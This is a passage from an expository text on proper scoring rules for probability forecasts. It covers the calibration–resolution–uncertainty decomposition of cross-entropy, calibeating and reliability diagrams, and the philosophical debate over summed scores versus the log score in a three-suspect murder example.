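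The first sum is the *refinement*, the penalty that would remain if someone corrected every report to the observed frequency. It can be split again by comparing it with the penalty of a forecaster like A. Write f̄ for the fraction of all days that were wet. Someone who reports f̄ every day has an average penalty of H(f̄). If we sort her days into B's groups and apply the formula above, the same penalty comes out as Σ wⱼH(fⱼ) + Σ wⱼD(fⱼ, f̄). Setting the two equal gives the refinement as H(f̄) − Σ wⱼD(fⱼ, f̄), and so

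average penalty = H(f̄) − Σ wⱼD(fⱼ, f̄) + Σ wⱼD(fⱼ, pⱼ).

The three terms are the *uncertainty*, the *resolution* and the miscalibration.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.611 | 0 | 0 | 0.611 |
| B | 0.611 | 0.147 | 0 | 0.464 |
| C | 0.611 | 0.147 | 0.054 | 0.519 |

(C's row is out by 0.001 because of rounding.)

The uncertainty depends only on the weather. The resolution measures how far each group's frequency of rain differs from the overall frequency, and in the logarithmic version it is the information the report carries about rain. B's reports carry 0.21 bits a day, out of the 0.88 bits needed to determine whether it rains.

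*Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition* presents this split as the information-theoretic counterpart of an older one for the Brier score. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) derived the split for every strictly proper scoring rule and any finite number of outcomes. He credits Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg with a similar 1982 result for yes-or-no events.

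Resolution depends only on how a forecaster sorts the days into groups, not on the probability given to each group. According to the guide *Forecast verification*, a system can have resolution even if its forecasts are wrong, as long as it separates one type of outcome from another. Someone who said 60% on B's dry-looking days and 10% on B's wet-looking days would have the same resolution as B but a terrible score. C's more extreme probabilities add no resolution, because C sorts the days no better than B.

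C beats A because its resolution, 0.147, is larger than its miscalibration, 0.054. An even bolder forecaster, D, who said 1% and 95% on the same two groups of days, would have a miscalibration of 0.309 and an average penalty of 0.773, much worse than A's. Under the Brier score, however, D does slightly better than A, with 0.204 against 0.210. Bröcker warns that one can't say in general how a score will rank unreliable forecasters, even when one is better informed than the other.

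### Why relabelling cannot help a calibrated forecaster

C's fault is easy to repair, because replacing every 5% with 10% and every 80% with 60% turns C into B. Any such fixed replacement of one report by another is a *relabelling*. A relabelling can merge groups but can't split one, because it depends only on the report.

A forecaster is calibrated if and only if no relabelling of her reports lowers her expected loss under any proper rule. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) states this theorem and traces it to *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998), adding that the original proof was for squared error but extends easily to other proper rules.

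We can prove this one group at a time. Within a group, a label r has the average penalty E(r, fⱼ), and propriety means that r = fⱼ minimizes it. A calibrated forecaster already reports fⱼ in every group, so relabelling cannot lower the average penalty. Conversely, if a group's label differs from fⱼ, changing it to fⱼ lowers the average penalty under any strictly proper rule. Binary cross-entropy is strictly proper, so checking this one rule is enough. If no relabelling lowers the average binary cross-entropy, the forecaster is calibrated.

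The theorem compares a forecaster only with relabelled versions of herself, so it doesn't imply that calibrated forecasters have low losses, or the converse. A is calibrated but has the highest loss of the first three forecasters, and C has a lower loss than A without being calibrated. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, call the two aims "generally incomparable" and say that a forecaster can be extremely miscalibrated with a near-optimal loss, which slightly overstates the case for binary cross-entropy. Miscalibration is one part of the penalty, so in the long run a forecaster whose average loss is within 0.01 of the best attainable has a miscalibration of at most 0.01. Since the divergence D(f, p) is at least 2(f − p)², the root-mean-square gap between her reports and the frequencies is at most about 7 percentage points, which is noticeable but hardly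 extreme.

The theorem matters most to people who act on forecasts. Suppose someone loses 0.7 for each needless precaution and 0.3 for each wet day without one, so her threshold for taking the precaution is a 0.7 chance of rain. With A's forecasts she never takes it and loses 30 × 0.3 = 9 over the 100 days. She also loses 9 with B's forecasts, because B's 60% is still below her threshold. With C's forecasts she takes the precaution on 40 days, 16 of them dry, and is unprepared on six wet days, so she loses 11.2 + 1.8 = 13. A's uninformative forecasts are therefore better for her than C's, although C has the better average score.

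Reporting 30% every day is one possible relabelling of B's forecasts, so by the theorem nobody with a decision of this kind does worse by trusting B than by trusting A. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this guarantee "no regrets". It pairs it with a second guarantee, "no surprises", which means that someone who trusts a calibrated forecaster suffers, on average, exactly the loss they would have predicted from the forecasts. C's average penalty would be 0.319 if C's reports were right, but it is 0.519.

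Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that measures of calibration should play no part in judging a finished forecasting system. In their view, calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for probabilities to be useful, and it is a diagnostic worth checking only if one can still change the system. They would choose between systems by the average proper score. This seems right for choosing between two forecasters for a known purpose, and they could reply to the example above that a person with a threshold of 0.7 should score forecasters by her own losses. But public forecasts have many users with different thresholds, and nobody can score the forecasts for each one. Calibration protects every user from doing worse than with the base rate, which a good average score does not.

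### Information lost before the report

Relabelling forecasts can remove miscalibration but can't add resolution. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, make this precise by tracking what the forecaster knew as well as what she reported. Under any proper rule, they split the expected loss into three parts: miscalibration, a *grouping* term for information the forecaster had but left out of her report, and the uncertainty that remains given everything she knew.

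Suppose B also knew the wind direction. On 20 of the 60% days the wind came off the sea and it rained on 18 of them, and on the other 20 it came off the land and it rained on 6. By saying 60% on all 40 days, B stayed calibrated and threw the distinction away. The grouping term is the entropy of the merged group minus the average entropy of its two parts, times the group's share of days:

0.4 × [H(0.6) − ½H(0.9) − ½H(0.3)] = 0.082.

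B's 0.464 is then 0.082 of lost information plus 0.382 of remaining uncertainty. C's penalty has the same two parts plus 0.054 of miscalibration. Someone who sees only C's reports can remove the 0.054, but removing the 0.082 requires the wind records. To get below 0.382, a forecaster would need better data, such as a satellite image.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado extend the chain with a further level for the state of the world, which splits the remaining uncertainty into a part that better data could remove and a part that nothing could. So "irreducible" always means irreducible given some body of information. In the logarithmic version, the grouping term is a conditional mutual information, which is the extra information about rain that the forecaster's data would give someone who already had her report.

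The same paper points out that combining calibrated forecasters doesn't generally produce a calibrated one. For example, averaging A's and B's forecasts gives 20% on the 60 drier days, when it rained 10% of the time, and 45% on the 40 wetter days, when it rained 60% of the time. Both are too close to the overall rain frequency of 30%. The averaged forecasts have a mean penalty of 0.504, which is better than A's but worse than B's.

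### Calibration without any knowledge of the weather

Foster and Vohra's paper is better known for a result that makes calibration look rather easy to achieve. They treated forecasting as a game in which Nature picks the weather and the forecaster picks a method. If the method involves no randomness, Nature can work out each forecast in advance and send rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every report below 50% then has a rain frequency of 100%, and every other report has a frequency of zero. If the forecaster randomises, Nature may know the probability of each report but not which one she will make. She can then bring her reports and the observed frequencies as close together as she likes, whatever the weather.

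She can pass a calibration test this way without knowing any meteorology, so passing is not evidence of expertise. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the example of a place where it rains every odd day and no even day. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their average binary cross-entropies are 0 and 0.693. A third, who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days, is miscalibrated, but her average of 0.288 is better than the second forecaster's because she too has seen the pattern. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be tested with the Brier score and not with calibration alone, and the same argument applies to binary cross-entropy.

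An expert who ran one of these calibration procedures would have to ignore what she knows about the weather. Foster and Hart asked whether she could become calibrated and keep her expertise. She can do so with hindsight by relabelling, but the relabelling of C used frequencies that nobody knew until day 100. They use *calibeating* to mean beating a forecaster's score by the amount of her miscalibration, as relabelling does, but while the forecasts are still coming in.

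Their simplest method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the *previous* days with that forecast. If C has said 80% on ten days so far and six were wet, C's next 80% becomes 60%. Foster and Hart proved that this works for any sequence of weather and forecasts, even one an adversary has chosen.

Under binary cross-entropy the plain version fails. After three dry days in a group it would announce 0%, and rain on the fourth would bring an infinite penalty. Foster and Hart give a modified version for the logarithmic rule. Laplace's old rule of succession shows how a modification can work. It counts one imaginary wet day and one imaginary dry day in each group, so that after k wet days out of m the forecast is (k + 1)/(m + 2). For a group that ends with k wet days out of n, the penalties add up to

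ln(n + 1) + ln(n! / (k!(n − k)!)),

in whatever order the wet days came. This exceeds the group's refinement total, nH(k/n), by at most ln(n + 1), which becomes negligible per day as n grows. Applied to C's forecasts, the rule has an average penalty of 0.504 over the 100 days, compared with C's own 0.519 and the 0.464 that hindsight would allow. Over 1,000 days with the same frequencies it would come down to 0.471.

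The method works only if the forecaster repeats the same probabilities. If every forecast is a new number, there are no earlier days with the same forecast to average, and Hu and colleagues explain that calibeating then can't achieve anything useful. The corrected forecasts may also be miscalibrated, so Foster and Hart built a second, randomised procedure that calibeats and is calibrated.

Several papers in 2026 examined how far these guarantees depend on squared error. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees covered only the Brier and logarithmic losses. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, proved that calibration in the squared sense implies calibration under every bounded proper rule, because the miscalibration under such a rule is at most a constant times the square root of the squared version. The result cannot extend to binary cross-entropy, which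 is unbounded, because a report of 0% for the hailstorm has a tiny squared miscalibration but an infinite logarithmic one. Clipping the reports before scoring makes the rule bounded, so the theorem applies.

A calibeating guarantee under one proper rule doesn't carry over to another, even when both rules are bounded. Calibeating compares refinements, and two proper rules can rank calibrated forecasters differently by how well they sort the days. Foster and Hart's counterexample uses the spherical score, another proper rule, but the 100 days of rain also give one for the two rules in the tables above. Suppose a calibrated forecaster says 0% on 38 days, all dry, and 30/62 (about 48%) on the other 62, of which 30 are wet. Her average Brier score is 0.155, worse than B's 0.150, but her binary cross-entropy is 0.429, better than B's 0.464. The logarithmic rule gives more credit for identifying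 days that were certain to be dry.

Foster and Hart fix this by grouping the days by both the original forecast and the new one, and calibeating these finer groups. That version holds for all bounded proper scoring rules simultaneously.

Hu and colleagues worked out how long such corrections take. Given any sequence of forecasts, their method brings the calibration error, measured as the average gap between report and frequency, down to at most ε while adding no more than ε² to the original loss. This takes on the order of 1/ε³ days, compared with 1/ε⁴ for the best earlier method, and they proved that no method can improve on that rate. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many days. The result applies to proper losses that change at a limited rate as the report changes, so it again covers binary cross-entropy only if the reports stay away from 0 and 1.

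### Measuring calibration on a short record

C said 80% on 40 days, and it rained on 24 of them instead of 32. If 80% had been the right probability on each of those days, and the days were independent, a shortfall that large would have had a probability of about 0.3%. C also said 5% on 60 days, and it rained on 6 of them instead of 3. An excess that large has a probability of about 8%, so chance could easily explain it. The decomposition counts both as miscalibration. Because observed frequencies fluctuate, even a forecaster who states the true probabilities will show some miscalibration, about 0.01 on average for two groups over 100 days.

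The problem gets much worse if a forecaster uses many different numbers. If she never repeats one, every group is a single day with a frequency of 0 or 1, and the formula attributes her entire penalty to miscalibration. The traditional remedy is to group similar reports into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot the frequency of rain in each bin against the average report in a *reliability diagram*. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. C's points lie above the diagonal at the low end and below it at the high end, which is the usual sign of overconfidence.

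The choice of bins can change a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three drastically different diagrams.

Their alternative, CORP, determines the bins from the data. It assumes only that a higher report shouldn't mean a lower chance of rain. It sorts the days by report, and wherever a group has a lower frequency of rain than the group below it, it merges the two and uses their joint frequency. It repeats this until the frequencies never fall as the reports rise. If it rained on 3 of ten days with a report of 20% and on 2 of ten days with a report of 30%, the two groups merge into one with a frequency of 25%. The procedure is a form of *isotonic regression*, and its result is the best non-decreasing relabelling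 of the record under every proper rule. The miscalibration is then the average score of the original reports minus that of the relabelled ones, and the three-part split is exact.

Theory also supports restricting the relabellings in this way. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan and colleagues explain that if reports may take any value, no finite sample is enough to estimate either the average gap between reports and frequencies or the largest gain that an arbitrary relabelling could bring. The largest gain from a non-decreasing relabelling, however, can be estimated from a finite sample.

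Dimitriadis and colleagues applied CORP to four sets of day-ahead rain forecasts for Niamey, covering 92 days of the 2016 rainy season. The scores are Brier scores with one squared term per forecast.

| Forecast | Average score | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Extended climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
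| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model from past data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The European ensemble comes from a world-leading system that runs a weather model 52 times and reports the share of runs with rain. In Niamey it scored worse than reporting the season's rain frequency every day, which would have scored 0.244, but it separated wet days from dry ones better than two of its three rivals. Its score suffered because its probabilities were miscalibrated. When it reported a 40% to 81% chance of rain (21 to 42 of the 52 runs), it rained 48% of the time. With perfectly calibrated probabilities the ensemble would have scored 0.200, but this figure is optimistic because the same 92 days are used to calibrate the probabilities and to score them. The statistical correction actually applied removed most of the miscalibration, but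 also about a third of the resolution.

### Seidenfeld's doubts

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld doubted that calibration was worth aiming for at all. Seidenfeld, in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), made three objections.

One concerns the evidence. He argued that a calibration curve means little unless we account for how the forecasts depend on each other. He is right, and this weakens the case against C, because rain comes in spells. If the 40 days on which C said 80% amounted to only ten independent trials, there would be a 12% chance of six or fewer being wet even if 80% were correct. Dimitriadis and colleagues give the same warning about the uncertainty bands on their diagrams, which they compute by assuming that the days are independent or at least interchangeable.

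Another objection starts from a theorem in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), which shows that a forecaster with coherent probabilities who learns the outcomes as she goes must expect to be calibrated in the long run. Seidenfeld concluded that long-run calibration can't favour one coherent forecaster over another, since each is already almost certain that she will be calibrated. But her certainty gives no one else evidence that she will be. C can be sure of being calibrated and still have 24 wet days where there should have been 32. C then has to decide how much of the difference was due to luck and how much to ignorance. *The calibration question* says a forecaster must make this judgement even if she regards probabilities as purely personal.

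Seidenfeld's remaining objection is the most damaging to calibration as a target. He argued that over a short run, a calibration score is improper and gives forecasters a reason to hedge. Suppose B knows that the true chance of rain is 10% on 60 days and 60% on the other 40, and that her employer will pay her according to squared miscalibration alone. If she reports these chances honestly, random variation in how often it rains in each group gives her an expected penalty of 0.0033. She can lower it to 0.0015 by withholding what she knows and saying 30% every day, because she then has only one frequency to match.

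But by the same calculation, hedging raises her expected penalty under the full Brier score from 0.15 to 0.21, because it lowers her resolution by far more than it reduces her miscalibration. Under binary cross-entropy, the penalty rises from 0.464 to 0.611. The objection is therefore a good reason not to pay forecasters for calibration alone, but not a reason to drop the miscalibration term from a proper score or to stop drawing reliability diagrams for forecasters whose pay doesn't depend on them.

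## Three suspects: summing over cells compared with scoring only the true cell

Exactly one of Tom, Dick and Harry committed a murder, and a detective gives each suspect a probability. Once the murderer confesses, we can grade the detective's report by the log score, which uses only the probability assigned to the murderer's cell, or by summed binary cross-entropy, which treats the report as answers to three yes-or-no questions, such as "Did Tom do it?"

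### Minimising cell by cell

Write qᵢ for the true probability that suspect i did it. The question about that suspect is just like the question about rain, so its expected penalty is lowest at pᵢ = qᵢ and nowhere else. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the events depend on each other, as they do here because Tom's guilt clears the other two. The detective's expected penalty is therefore

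E(p, q) = Σᵢ [−qᵢ ln pᵢ − (1 − qᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

Reporting the true probability qᵢ for every cell minimises the expected value of every term at once. Any other report raises at least one of these expected values and lowers none. The qᵢ add up to 1, so together they form a coherent report. Summed binary cross-entropy is therefore strictly proper.

Each term splits into an entropy and a divergence, as it did for rain, so

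E(p, q) = Σᵢ H(qᵢ) + Σᵢ D(qᵢ, pᵢ),

where H and D are the formulas for a single event. In the football match, with true probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the three entropies are 0.693, 0.611 and 0.500, which add up to the honest forecaster's 1.804. The bolder report (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) adds divergences of 0.087, 0.028 and 0.044, which bring the total to 1.964.

The log score needs a different proof. Its expected value is −Σᵢ qᵢ ln pᵢ, and each term on its own would be lowest at pᵢ = 1. What prevents the detective from reporting 1 for everybody is the requirement that her reports add up to 1. Given that requirement, the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1 shows that

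Σᵢ qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) = 0,

with equality only when p = q, so the log score is strictly proper too.

### What the false cells add

If suspect k did it, the summed penalty is

−ln pₖ − Σ ln(1 − pⱼ), with the sum running over the innocent suspects j.

This sum is the log score plus a penalty for the probabilities on the false cells. With two cells, the penalty is another −ln pₖ, so the sum is exactly twice the log score. With three or more cells, the penalty depends on how the detective divided the remaining probability. The table shows some possible divisions when Tom is guilty.

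| Report (Tom, Dick, Harry) | Log score | Charge for false cells | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.357 | 0.325 | 0.682 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.357 | 0.329 | 0.685 |
| (0.7, 0, 0.3) | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.713 |
| (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) | 2.303 | 1.196 | 3.498 |
| (0.1, 0.9, 0) | 2.303 | 2.303 | 4.605 |

The curve −ln(1 − x) gets steeper as x grows, so for a given pₖ the total penalty on the false cells is lowest when they share the remaining probability equally and highest when one of them has all of it. This penalty lies between 1 − pₖ and −ln pₖ. The sum over all cells is therefore never more than twice the log score, and when the detective gives the right suspect a high probability, how he divides the rest makes little difference.

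For coherent reports, the penalty for probability placed on the false cells is itself a strictly proper score, because the numbers 1 − pⱼ have a fixed total and so the proof for the log score also applies to them. Adding this penalty to the log score preserves the detective's incentive to be honest, but it can change which of two mistaken detectives has the lower expected penalty. Suppose the evidence supports probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

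| Report | Extra expected log score | Extra expected sum |
|---|---|---|
| (0.84, 0.08, 0.08) | 0.0151 | 0.0291 |
| (0.9, 0.02, 0.08) | 0.0223 | 0.0233 |

The detective who said 0.84 understated the case against Tom, while her colleague was right about Tom but misjudged how Dick and Harry compare. The first detective does better under the log score, but her colleague does better under the sum over cells. When Tom is guilty, which is nine times in ten, the sum also penalises the first detective for overstating the case against both Dick and Harry. Her colleague overstated the case against one of them and understated it against the other, so the effects of those errors nearly cancel.

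### Only the logarithm can ignore the false cells

A scoring rule is *local* if its penalty depends only on the probability given to the true cell. With two cells every rule is local, because that probability determines the other one. With three or more, only one family of strictly proper rules is local.

Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, looked for ways to grade students who assign probabilities to the possible answers to a test question. For questions with two answers, they found a virtually inexhaustible number of scoring systems under which a student could maximise her expected score only by reporting her true probabilities. For more than two answers, they reported the "negative result" that such a system must be logarithmic if the score depends smoothly on the probability given to the correct answer and on nothing else.

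The proof is short. Let the penalty be f(pₖ), where f has a slope everywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the true probabilities of the first two cells are x and y, and other cells take up the rest. Starting from the honest report, the forecaster moves a small amount t from the second cell to the first. Only two terms of her expected penalty change, and they become

x f(x + t) + y f(y − t).

Under a proper rule this must be lowest at t = 0, so its slope there is zero and x f′(x) = y f′(y).

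The equation holds for any positive x and y that add up to less than 1. Two larger numbers, such as 0.7 and 0.8, can each be compared with 0.1, so x f′(x) has the same value everywhere. Call this value −a. Then f′(x) = −a/x, and therefore

f(x) = −a ln x + b.

The constant a must be positive, because a = 0 would make every report equally good and a < 0 would make the honest report the worst. So the rule is the log score, up to a positive multiple and an added constant.

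With only two cells, y must be 1 − x. The equation then relates the slope at x only to the slope at 1 − x, so half the curve can be chosen freely. For example, the squared error f(x) = (1 − x)² satisfies the equation because x f′(x) = −2x(1 − x) is the same at x and at 1 − x.

McCutcheon showed in 2019 that the theorem holds without assuming that f has a slope, but mathematicians had already proved this. According to Aczel and Ostrowski, in *On the Characterization of Shannon's Entropy by Shannon's Inequality*, P. Fischer published a proof in 1972, and Alfréd Rényi wrote a more elegant one that he never published. Aczel and Ostrowski shortened Rényi's proof in two ways.

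They start from a comparison of finite steps. If the honest report is best, moving t from the second cell to the first can't lower the expected penalty, so

x[f(x + t) − f(x)] ≥ y[f(y) − f(y − t)].

Applying this to a pair of reports in both directions shows that f never increases with the probability on the true cell. It therefore has a slope at almost every point. If y is one such point, dividing the inequality by t and letting t shrink to zero, then doing the same for a step the other way, shows that f has a slope at every other x, equal to y f′(y)/x. The smooth proof then applies.

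With two cells, a strictly proper rule need not be continuous. McCutcheon's example adds a penalty to the squared error (1 − p)², where p is the report on the true cell. The penalty is 3 if p is below 1/3, and 1 if p is between 1/3 and 2/3. In terms of decisions, the squared error represents users whose thresholds are evenly spread, and the penalty adds two large groups of users, one with a threshold of 1/3 and the other with a threshold of 2/3.

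Douven's *Scoring in Context* credits the theorem to John McCarthy's 1956 paper. Aczel and Ostrowski explain that McCarthy announced it there but attributed it to the mathematician Andrew Gleason, gave no proof, and left out the condition that there be more than two cells, without which the theorem is false.

### Should it matter how the false cells share their probability?

The theorem implies that every strictly proper rule for three or more cells, except the log score, must let the probabilities on the false cells affect the grade.

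Douven describes an election for university president with three candidates. David gives them probabilities of (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), Emma (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and Frank (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The third candidate wins. All three have a log score of 0.916. Summing binary cross-entropy over the cells gives Frank a penalty of 1.630 and the other two 1.715 each. David and Emma should clearly get the same grade, at least if neither losing candidate was in any sense closer to winning, but it is less clear why Frank should get a better one.

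McCutcheon thinks a forecaster's penalty shouldn't depend on how he divided probability among the false cells. One of his two arguments starts from how evidence confirms theories. If two theories give an event different probabilities and the event happens, the evidence favours the theory that gave it the higher probability, however each theory divided the rest. So if accuracy is to agree with confirmation, the penalty can depend only on the probability given to the true cell. Selten acknowledged this connection with likelihood but thought the log score's other faults outweighed it.

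The other argument uses an experiment with a coin and a die, both of uncertain bias. Someone tosses the coin and stops if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she rolls the die. The three cells are heads, tails followed by a six, and tails followed by something else. Amy reports (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and Beatrice reports (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). They agree about the coin, but Amy gives the die a 1/3 chance of landing six and Beatrice gives it a 1/2 chance.

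The coin lands heads. Amy's summed penalty is 0.685 and Beatrice's is 0.682, even though they disagree only about the die, which nobody rolled. The same objection applies to any division of probability among false cells, because the occurrence of the true cell never tests that division.

The gap does not harm Amy's incentives. If she is right about the die, she loses 0.0035 to Beatrice when the coin lands heads and gains 0.075 on average when it lands tails, so she comes out ahead by about 0.020 per experiment. McCutcheon's complaint is about the grade after a single toss, and it is correct as a complaint about evidence.

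But heads does settle any bet on the false cells. If people can buy tickets that pay 1 when the coin lands tails and the die doesn't land six, only those who trust Amy will buy them at prices between 0.15 and 0.20. Only those who trust Beatrice will buy tickets on tails and a six at prices between 0.10 and 0.15. Heads makes all these tickets worthless. Amy's followers paid more for theirs, so they lose more, and adding up the losses with binary cross-entropy's weights gives a difference of 0.0035. The sum over cells therefore measures how much the separate probabilities cost the people who act on them, while the log score measures how well the forecast as a whole predicted what happened.

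The philosopher James Joyce once defended a principle that would rule out the log score. He held that if two different reports are equally inaccurate, the report halfway between them must be more accurate than either. The log score violates this principle when the first cell is true, because it gives (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and their midpoint, (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), the same score. The sum over cells satisfies the principle.

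Joyce's later argument for convexity imagines a pill that randomly raises or lowers a person's probability for an event by 0.01. If the event happens and the penalty is convex, the pill does more harm than good on average, so one should advise against taking it. McCutcheon accepts this for two cells. With three, however, a pill might leave the probability of the true cell unchanged and randomly shift a little between the false ones. He sees no risk in taking that pill, because it doesn't move the person towards or away from the truth. By then Joyce already treated convexity as optional.

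McCutcheon also objects that rules like the sum become impossible to compute when there are very many cells. His example of a knockout tournament with 64 competitors has 2⁶³ possible outcomes. The log score needs only the probability of the outcome that happened, but the sum seems to need all 2⁶³ reports. This difficulty largely disappears for summed binary cross-entropy, because when every cell has a tiny probability, the penalties for the false cells add up to almost exactly 1, however the forecaster divided the probability. If no cell has a probability above 2⁻³⁰, the sum equals the log score plus 1 to within about a billionth.

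### Ruling out Harry

Lewis and Fallis argue that the summed score isn't a measure of accuracy, because it can get worse when someone rules out a false possibility. In their example, Tom is the murderer, but the detective's report for Tom, Dick and Harry is (1/13, 6/13, 6/13). She then gets conclusive evidence that Harry is innocent, which doesn't bear on whether Tom or Dick is the more likely murderer. She *conditionalises*, setting Harry's probability to zero and scaling up the others in proportion, so her new report is (1/7, 6/7, 0).

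| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom (guilty) | 2.565 | 1.946 | −0.619 |
| Dick | 0.619 | 1.946 | +1.327 |
| Harry | 0.619 | 0 | −0.619 |
| Summed binary cross-entropy | 3.803 | 3.892 | +0.089 |

The log score counts only Tom's row, so it improves from 2.56 to 1.95. The sum gets worse because the score for Dick's cell rises by more than the other two scores fall together.

It seems obvious to Lewis and Fallis that the detective's beliefs have become more accurate, because the detective has ruled out a false hypothesis and kept the odds between Tom and Dick at one to six. They therefore require the penalty to fall whenever a false cell's probability drops to zero and the other cells' probabilities keep their ratios. They call this requirement *Elimination*.

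The sum violates this requirement only when the detective's initial probabilities are badly wrong. If the two innocent suspects are equally likely, ruling one out raises the sum only when Tom's initial probability is below about 8.7%. For the Brier score, the limit is about 15.5%. The limit can be higher when the innocent suspects are not equally likely. In *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, Dunn (2018) gives an example in which moving from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.25, 0.75, 0) raises the sum from 2.749 to 2.773.

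Many other rules have the same problem. Lewis and Fallis prove that Elimination fails for every strictly proper rule that adds up continuous penalties over the cells and treats truth and falsity symmetrically. If Tom's probability is zero, moving from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1, 0) raises the total penalty. This is because someone who believes a yes-or-no event has a probability of 1/2 must expect a lower penalty from reporting 1/2 than from reporting certainty. By symmetry, two reports of 1/2 therefore have a lower total penalty than one certainty that is right and one that is wrong. Because the penalties are continuous, the total still rises if Tom starts with a sufficiently small positive probability, and then the move is an ordinary elimination.

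The proof doesn't cover asymmetric rules, and Lewis and Fallis leave open whether one of them might do better, although they consider symmetry plausible in itself. MacKay's earthquake rule is asymmetric. Its penalty is the reported probability p, plus −ln p if the event happens. Over the cells of a coherent report the p terms add up to 1, so the total is the log score plus 1, which falls in every elimination. But if we also grade the negations, such as "Tom didn't do it", the total becomes summed binary cross-entropy plus a constant, which can rise in an elimination.

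Elimination matters to philosophers who want to derive the rules of rational belief from the aim of accuracy. The usual proof that a person's probabilities should obey the probability axioms relies on an additive rule, such as the sum over cells. Lewis and Fallis accept that the proof is mathematically sound, but deny that a rule which fails Elimination can also explain why people should conditionalise.

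### Is the detective really worse off?

Conditionalising still lowers the detective's *expected* penalty. After the evidence clears Harry, she gives Dick a probability of 6/7 and Tom 1/7. Updating cuts her summed penalty from 1.472 to 0.308 if Dick did it, and raises it from 3.803 to 3.892 if Tom did. Weighted by her new probabilities, the expected penalty falls from 1.81 to 0.82, so she was right to update even though her actual penalty rose.

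Lewis and Fallis don't dispute this. They ask whether she has become more accurate, as judged by someone who knows that Tom did it. They add that a rule can be strictly proper without measuring accuracy sensibly. A weighted Brier score that gave a million times as much weight to whether squirrels eat nuts as to any other proposition would still be strictly proper. Dunn, who defends additive scores against them, agrees that the outsider's question is fair.

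Another reply is that the evidence misled her. Five heads in a row from a fair coin are misleading, because they favour the false hypothesis that the coin is biased. Lewis and Fallis answer that the evidence about Harry favours nobody over Tom, and could not have appeared if Harry had done it. Joyce suggested to them that the initial probabilities were to blame, since they "aim" the shift that the evidence produces. With better ones, the same evidence would have moved her towards the truth. Lewis and Fallis see no independent reason why neutral evidence should need aiming. They also object that scientists often start out thinking the true theory implausible, and make progress by eliminating its rivals.

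Their argument from science is much stronger against the Brier score than against summed binary cross-entropy. Suppose a true theory has many rivals, each three times as likely as it is, and scientists eliminate them one by one. The Brier score gets worse at every step until the last rival is eliminated. Under summed binary cross-entropy, with ten rivals each six times as likely as the truth, the penalty falls from 5.15 to 3.80 as the first eight are eliminated, rises to 3.89 when only one is left, and then drops to zero. With equally likely rivals, only the step that leaves one rival can raise the sum, however implausible the truth was at the start.

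At that step, a large amount of probability lands on a single falsehood. Dunn argues that this is a real loss of accuracy, because accuracy involves giving low probability to falsehoods as well as high probability to truths. If Tom did it, a detective who is certain that Dick did it and one who is split evenly between Dick and Harry both give the truth zero probability. But the second detective gives no falsehood more than 1/2, so she resembles someone who suspends judgement, whereas the first firmly believes something false.

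Lewis and Fallis grant that concentrating probability on one falsehood can count against a report. In their view, moving from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/7, 6/7, 0) makes the detective less accurate because Tom's probability does not rise. In an elimination, Tom's probability rises by the same factor as Dick's, and they hold that this gain must always outweigh the concentration. It follows that the move from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1, 0) must be neutral, which they admit is less than intuitive. Dunn thinks there is no fixed rule for when the gain outweighs the concentration, and that proper scores differ only over how much confidence in one falsehood is too much.

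Much therefore depends on whether factors are the right comparison. Tom's probability rises by 0.066 and Dick's by 0.396. In *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, Park compares these differences instead, and requires that a penalty not rise if the truth gains at least as much probability as every falsehood. He proves that the summed log rule and the Brier score meet this requirement. He also shows that eliminating a suspect improves the score under every strictly proper rule when the remaining suspects are equally likely.

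Park's requirement makes the sum look less arbitrary, but it doesn't cover the detective's case, where the truth gains less than a falsehood. Conditionalising multiplies each probability by a factor, which is a reason to judge the evidence by those factors. But Dunn has the better argument about the accuracy of the detective's final report, at least if other people will act on it.

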